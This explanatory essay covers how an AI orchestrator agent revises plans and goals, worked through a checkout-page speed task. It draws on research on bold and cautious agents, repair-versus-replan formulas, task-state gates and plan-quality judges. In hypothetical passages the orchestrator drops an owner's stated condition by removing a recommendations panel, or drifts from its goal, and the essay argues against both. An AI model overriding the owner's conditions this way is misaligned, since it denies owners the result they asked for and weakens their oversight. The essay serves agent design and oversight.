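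Cohen and Levesque also allow a goal to depend on the agent's reason for having it, so an agent that stops believing the reason can drop the goal. If the orchestrator is speeding up the page because slow loading drives customers away, it can drop the task after reading the payment report. If it is speeding up the page because the owner wants it faster, it can tell the owner what the report found, and the owner can decide whether to withdraw the request. An orchestrator should treat the owner's wish as its reason, because the owner may want a fast page for other reasons too.

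### Bold and cautious agents

How often an agent should reconsider depends on how quickly its surroundings change. Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, tested this in a version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent earns points by reaching holes that appear and disappear. Bold agents finished their current plan before reconsidering, while cautious agents reconsidered at every opportunity.

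Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents spent time reconsidering their plans but rarely improved them. Faster change favored cautious agents, because bold ones kept heading for holes that had disappeared. Feng and colleagues found a similar tradeoff in PORCHESTRA, where checking subagents more often helped when tasks changed but could lower success overall.

On an ordinary afternoon, the checkout code probably changes little, so an orchestrator can finish a piece of work before it reviews the plan. If other people are editing the page just before a sale, it should review the plan more often. But Tileworld is evidence only about plans, because its agents could change which hole they were heading for but not what earned points.

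### Repair, replan or abandon

Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, adds the question of how much of a plan to change. When something breaks part of the plan, the agent can repair that part, write a new plan, or abandon the goal, which includes handing it to a person. Tewari compares repair with a new plan by calculating

φ(*d*) = [*c*<sub>P</sub> − *c*<sub>R</sub>(*d*)] − Δ(*d*) + σ*n*[δ<sub>P</sub> − δ<sub>R</sub>(*d*)]

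Here *n* is the number of steps left in the plan, and *d* is the share of them that the agent now has to recheck.

| Part of the formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *c*<sub>P</sub> − *c*<sub>R</sub>(*d*) | Computing cost saved by repair: the cost of a new plan minus the cost of a repair |
| Δ(*d*) | Quality lost by repair, compared with the best new plan |
| δ<sub>P</sub> − δ<sub>R</sub>(*d*) | How much more of the plan a new plan would change than a repair would, per step |
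| σ | Price of each unit of change to others who rely on the plan, such as a person who approved it or an agent working from it |

Repairing the plan is better than replanning when φ is positive. As the depth of the damage, *d*, increases, repair takes more resources, loses more quality and changes more of the plan, so φ falls. The best policy is therefore to repair shallow damage and replan after deep damage, unless others rely on the plan so heavily that repair is always better. The agent should abandon the goal if neither repairing nor replanning is worth more than what it could do instead.

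In a ten-step plan, say that repair would save 1 unit of computing, lose 4 units of quality and change two steps, while a new plan would change eight. Then

φ = 1 − 4 + 6σ

so repair is better only if each changed step costs others more than 0.5. An orchestrator working alone should write the new plan. If several subagents are already working from the old one, it may do better to keep the patched version.

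As language models reduce the computation needed for planning, keeping an old plan saves less of it. Tewari shows that when replanning takes no resources and nobody relies on the old plan, the best policy is to replan after every disturbance. An orchestrator designed without a penalty for changing plans might therefore revise its plan after almost every report, even when other agents or the owner depend on it.

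The damage also depends on how the steps are connected. If each step in a ten-step plan needs the one before it, a fault in the first step puts all ten in question, while a fault in the last affects only itself. When every step is equally likely to break, the average is

(10 + 9 + … + 1) / 10 = 5.5

If the same ten steps form two separate chains of five, the average is (5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1) / 5 = 3. Tewari's general formula is 1 + *R*/*n*, where *R* counts the pairs of steps in which one depends on the other, directly or indirectly. *R* is 45 for the single chain and 20 for the two shorter ones. An orchestrator that keeps its work on the panel separate from its work on the server therefore has less to recheck if one report turns out to be wrong. These figures are upper limits on the damage, because later steps may still be valid after the broken one is replaced.

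A longer version of the model assumes that each repair makes the plan harder to maintain, so after enough repairs the agent does better to rebuild it. Similarly, an orchestrator that has patched its plan after six reports might start again from the owner's request.

Tewari checked the mathematics by computer but didn't test the model with agents. The paper cites a benchmark of travel-planning agents in which replanning, repair and small edits each did best in some situations. That result fits the model but doesn't show what values to use for a real task.

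The model assigns values to changes in plans but does not represent who may change a goal. It treats giving up as another option with a payoff. Unless the plan's value included the owner's condition, the model could rate removing the panel as an excellent repair.

### Rules for the goal itself

An orchestrator therefore needs stricter rules for changing its goal than for changing its plan. In *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose that an agent use separate processes to maintain its goal and to revise it, an idea they take from mid-20th-century research on self-regulating systems. A fast process keeps the agent working towards its current goal, partly by periodically restoring the task's original wording to its context. A slow process revises the goal if the agent keeps failing despite these corrections. It can reformulate the goal, divide it into new subgoals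 or ask a person. Wang and colleagues argue that an agent that combines the two processes becomes either too rigid or prone to drift.

This position paper reports no experiment, and its slow process gives the agent more freedom than an orchestrator should have. Repeated failures to speed up the panel wouldn't show that the owner no longer wants it faster. The orchestrator can divide the work differently on its own authority, but only the owner can change the goal.

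An orchestrator can apply this separation by keeping two records. The first contains the user's exact words, and only the user can change it. The second contains the orchestrator's current reading of those words, such as "loaded means that every item is visible and usable", and the source of each entry. The orchestrator can revise its reading, but it checks each new version against the first record. It may conclude that the user meant something other than the literal wording, but anyone can still check that conclusion against the original.

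The evidence for a change should be in proportion to what the orchestrator could lose by making it. If a change gains *G* when the reason for it is true and loses *L* when it is false, the change is worth making only when the probability *p* that the reason is true satisfies

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

Changing the order of work might save an hour or waste an hour, so the reason only needs to be more likely true than false. Giving up on a fast panel might save one day's work but lose something worth nine days' work, so the orchestrator should be at least 90 percent sure that a fast panel is impossible. Even if it were certain, it would still need permission, so a change to the end goal has to pass both tests, intent and entitlement.

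| What would change | Evidence needed | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The order of work | A plausible report | The orchestrator |
| A method that is hard to undo | The report and the evidence behind it | The orchestrator, if the method is within the request |
| The reading of a vague condition | A comparison with the user's exact words | The orchestrator, if the result is acceptable on any reasonable reading; otherwise the user |
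| The end, or a condition the user stated | A check by someone other than the subagent that reported the problem | The user |

### How strongly a record should bind an agent

A record of the user's conditions can only help if it affects what the orchestrator does. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, tested four ways of using such a record. A simulated user gave an agent a purchasing plan, asked for its steps out of order and cancelled one of them partway through. The user also mentioned finished steps in ways that could look like new orders. To succeed, the agent had to carry out every permitted step exactly once, repeat a step only when told to, and do nothing else. These are the results for Qwen3-235B on ten-step plans:

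| What the agent received | Success without reasoning before each reply | Success with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 38% | 80% |
| An accurate checklist as well | 55% | 80% |
| An instruction each turn, based on a record of the task | 84% | 88% |
| The same instruction, and a gate that refused forbidden actions | 98% | 95% |

Having the right information often wasn't enough. In one case, the agent wrote that a step was already marked as done and then did it again. Reasoning helped a great deal, and with it the difference between the last two methods was no longer statistically significant.

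A gate also enforces mistakes in the record. When Zhang and colleagues introduced about two errors per episode into the record, the gate's success rate fell from 98 to 41 percent. On PM-Bench, where an agent has to recognise from ordinary text that something is due, a smaller model scored 0.63 with the conversation alone and 0.55 with a gate. The gate refused about 22 of the model's choices per run, and 17 of those were correct.

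An orchestrator should have a gate for limits that code can check, such as a ban on changing the payment files before the audit ends. A limit like "Change nothing customers see" takes judgement, because a gate that compared screenshots would block harmless work whenever the panel showed new products. For limits like this, the orchestrator should see the owner's words when it makes each decision, and ask the owner about doubtful cases.

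Developers also have to decide what can change the record. In this experiment, a step counted as done only when the agent's action produced a valid receipt, and claiming the step was done had no effect. An orchestrator could apply the same rule to reports. If a subagent writes that a condition no longer applies, the condition should stay in the record until the owner confirms the change. The experiment used one agent and a scripted, cooperative user, so it didn't test conflicts between a record and a subagent's report.

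### Judging whether a new plan was justified

*What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of language-model judges that each check a different part of an agent's work. GPA stands for goal, plan and action. The plan-quality judge assesses how well the plan would achieve the goal and, if the agent has replanned, whether the new plan adequately addresses what prompted the change.

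Jia and colleagues tested their judges on records of a manager agent that delegated searches to another agent, much as an orchestrator does. People had marked 281 errors in the test records, but only 14 concerned plan quality. The plan-quality judge found 10 of the 14. Only 37 percent of the errors it flagged matched ones that people had marked, although the researchers found that people had missed some real errors. Fourteen cases, which include faults in first plans as well as revised ones, are too few to show how well the judge assesses replanning. This judge was also the least consistent when scoring the same records repeatedly, until the researchers used an automated method to improve its instructions.

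Checking whether a new plan addresses what triggered it is useful, but a bad plan can pass this check. For example, removing a panel fully addresses a report that the panel is slow. The judge should also see the owner's exact words and say which part of the request, if any, the new plan would no longer meet, and whether the owner has agreed to that change.

### Applying the rules to the checkout page

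In the first version of the checkout case, the timings are enough for the orchestrator to start with the panel. Removing the panel would break a condition the owner stated, so that decision is the owner's. But the orchestrator doesn't need to ask yet, because it may be able to make the panel fast enough to satisfy the whole request.

If that fails, and a separate check confirms that the recommendations really do take more than two seconds to arrive, the orchestrator should hand the choice back:

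> You asked for a page that loads in under two seconds with no visible change. I can't do both, because the recommendations take at least 2.1 seconds to arrive. I could show them after the rest of the page, which would be ready in 1.8 seconds, or show everything together in about 3 seconds. One order in ten includes a recommended product, so I haven't removed the recommendations. Which would you prefer?

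The wording of the orchestrator's question matters as much as the wording of the report. If the orchestrator asked only, "May I remove a slow third-party widget?", the owner might say yes without realising that this meant removing the recommendations. The orchestrator would then have formal permission but poor evidence of what the owner wanted. A question can also create a preference the user didn't have before, as Drift-Bench++ assumes. The orchestrator should therefore record the answer as a new instruction and keep the original request beside it.

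In the payment case, the orchestrator should keep working on the page, because the owner hasn't withdrawn the request. It should also tell the owner about the failures soon. If the shop receives 600 payments a day and one in twelve fails, waiting two days to mention it would mean another 100 failed payments. It's worth quickly checking the logs first, since a false alarm would interrupt the owner needlessly. The orchestrator can then ask whether the owner wants the fault repaired and by whom, and whether the faster page is still worth the work.

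### The cost of asking

Each question takes some of the time the owner hoped to save by delegating. If the owner would object to a change with probability *q*, and an unwanted change would cause a loss *L*, asking is worthwhile when *qL* is greater than the loss from the interruption. A 2 percent chance of ten minutes' extra work averages 12 seconds, which doesn't justify a one-minute interruption, but an even chance of losing a day's orders from the panel is enough to justify one. This calculation applies only to choices that the request leaves open, because the orchestrator needs permission for the others however long the interruption takes.

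Tewari's model also covers reviews that take a fixed amount of effort, however small the change. A repair and a new plan both require that same effort, so it doesn't affect the choice between them, but it can make keeping a slightly worse plan better than changing it. It is also a reason to put several minor questions in one message. The payment failures shouldn't be held for such a message, because the delay itself does harm. While the orchestrator waits for an answer, it can do work that doesn't depend on the answer or prepare the proposed change on a test copy.

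Frequent questions can also make approval routine. Imagine a task with 20 proposed changes, one of which the owner would refuse after reading it carefully. If the orchestrator asks about all 20, and the owner reads only 40 percent of them carefully, the chance of stopping the bad change is 0.40. If it asks about only the four most doubtful, the owner might read 85 percent carefully. Provided that the bad change is among those four nine times out of ten, the chance of stopping it rises to

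0.9 × 0.85 ≈ 0.77

These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on how well the orchestrator chooses. If the bad change were among the four only 40 percent of the time, the chance of stopping it would be 0.34, lower than if the orchestrator asked about everything. A subagent's report may have made the bad change look harmless, so the orchestrator can't safely choose by its own sense of what is doubtful.

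The owner can reduce questions by giving permission in advance, for example for the panel to appear up to half a second late. Other changes should go to the owner however harmless they look, including any that contradict the owner's words or that the orchestrator couldn't undo. A gate could also help by keeping every new version of the checkout page off the live site until the owner has approved that exact version, because checking for an approval requires no judgement about what customers would notice.
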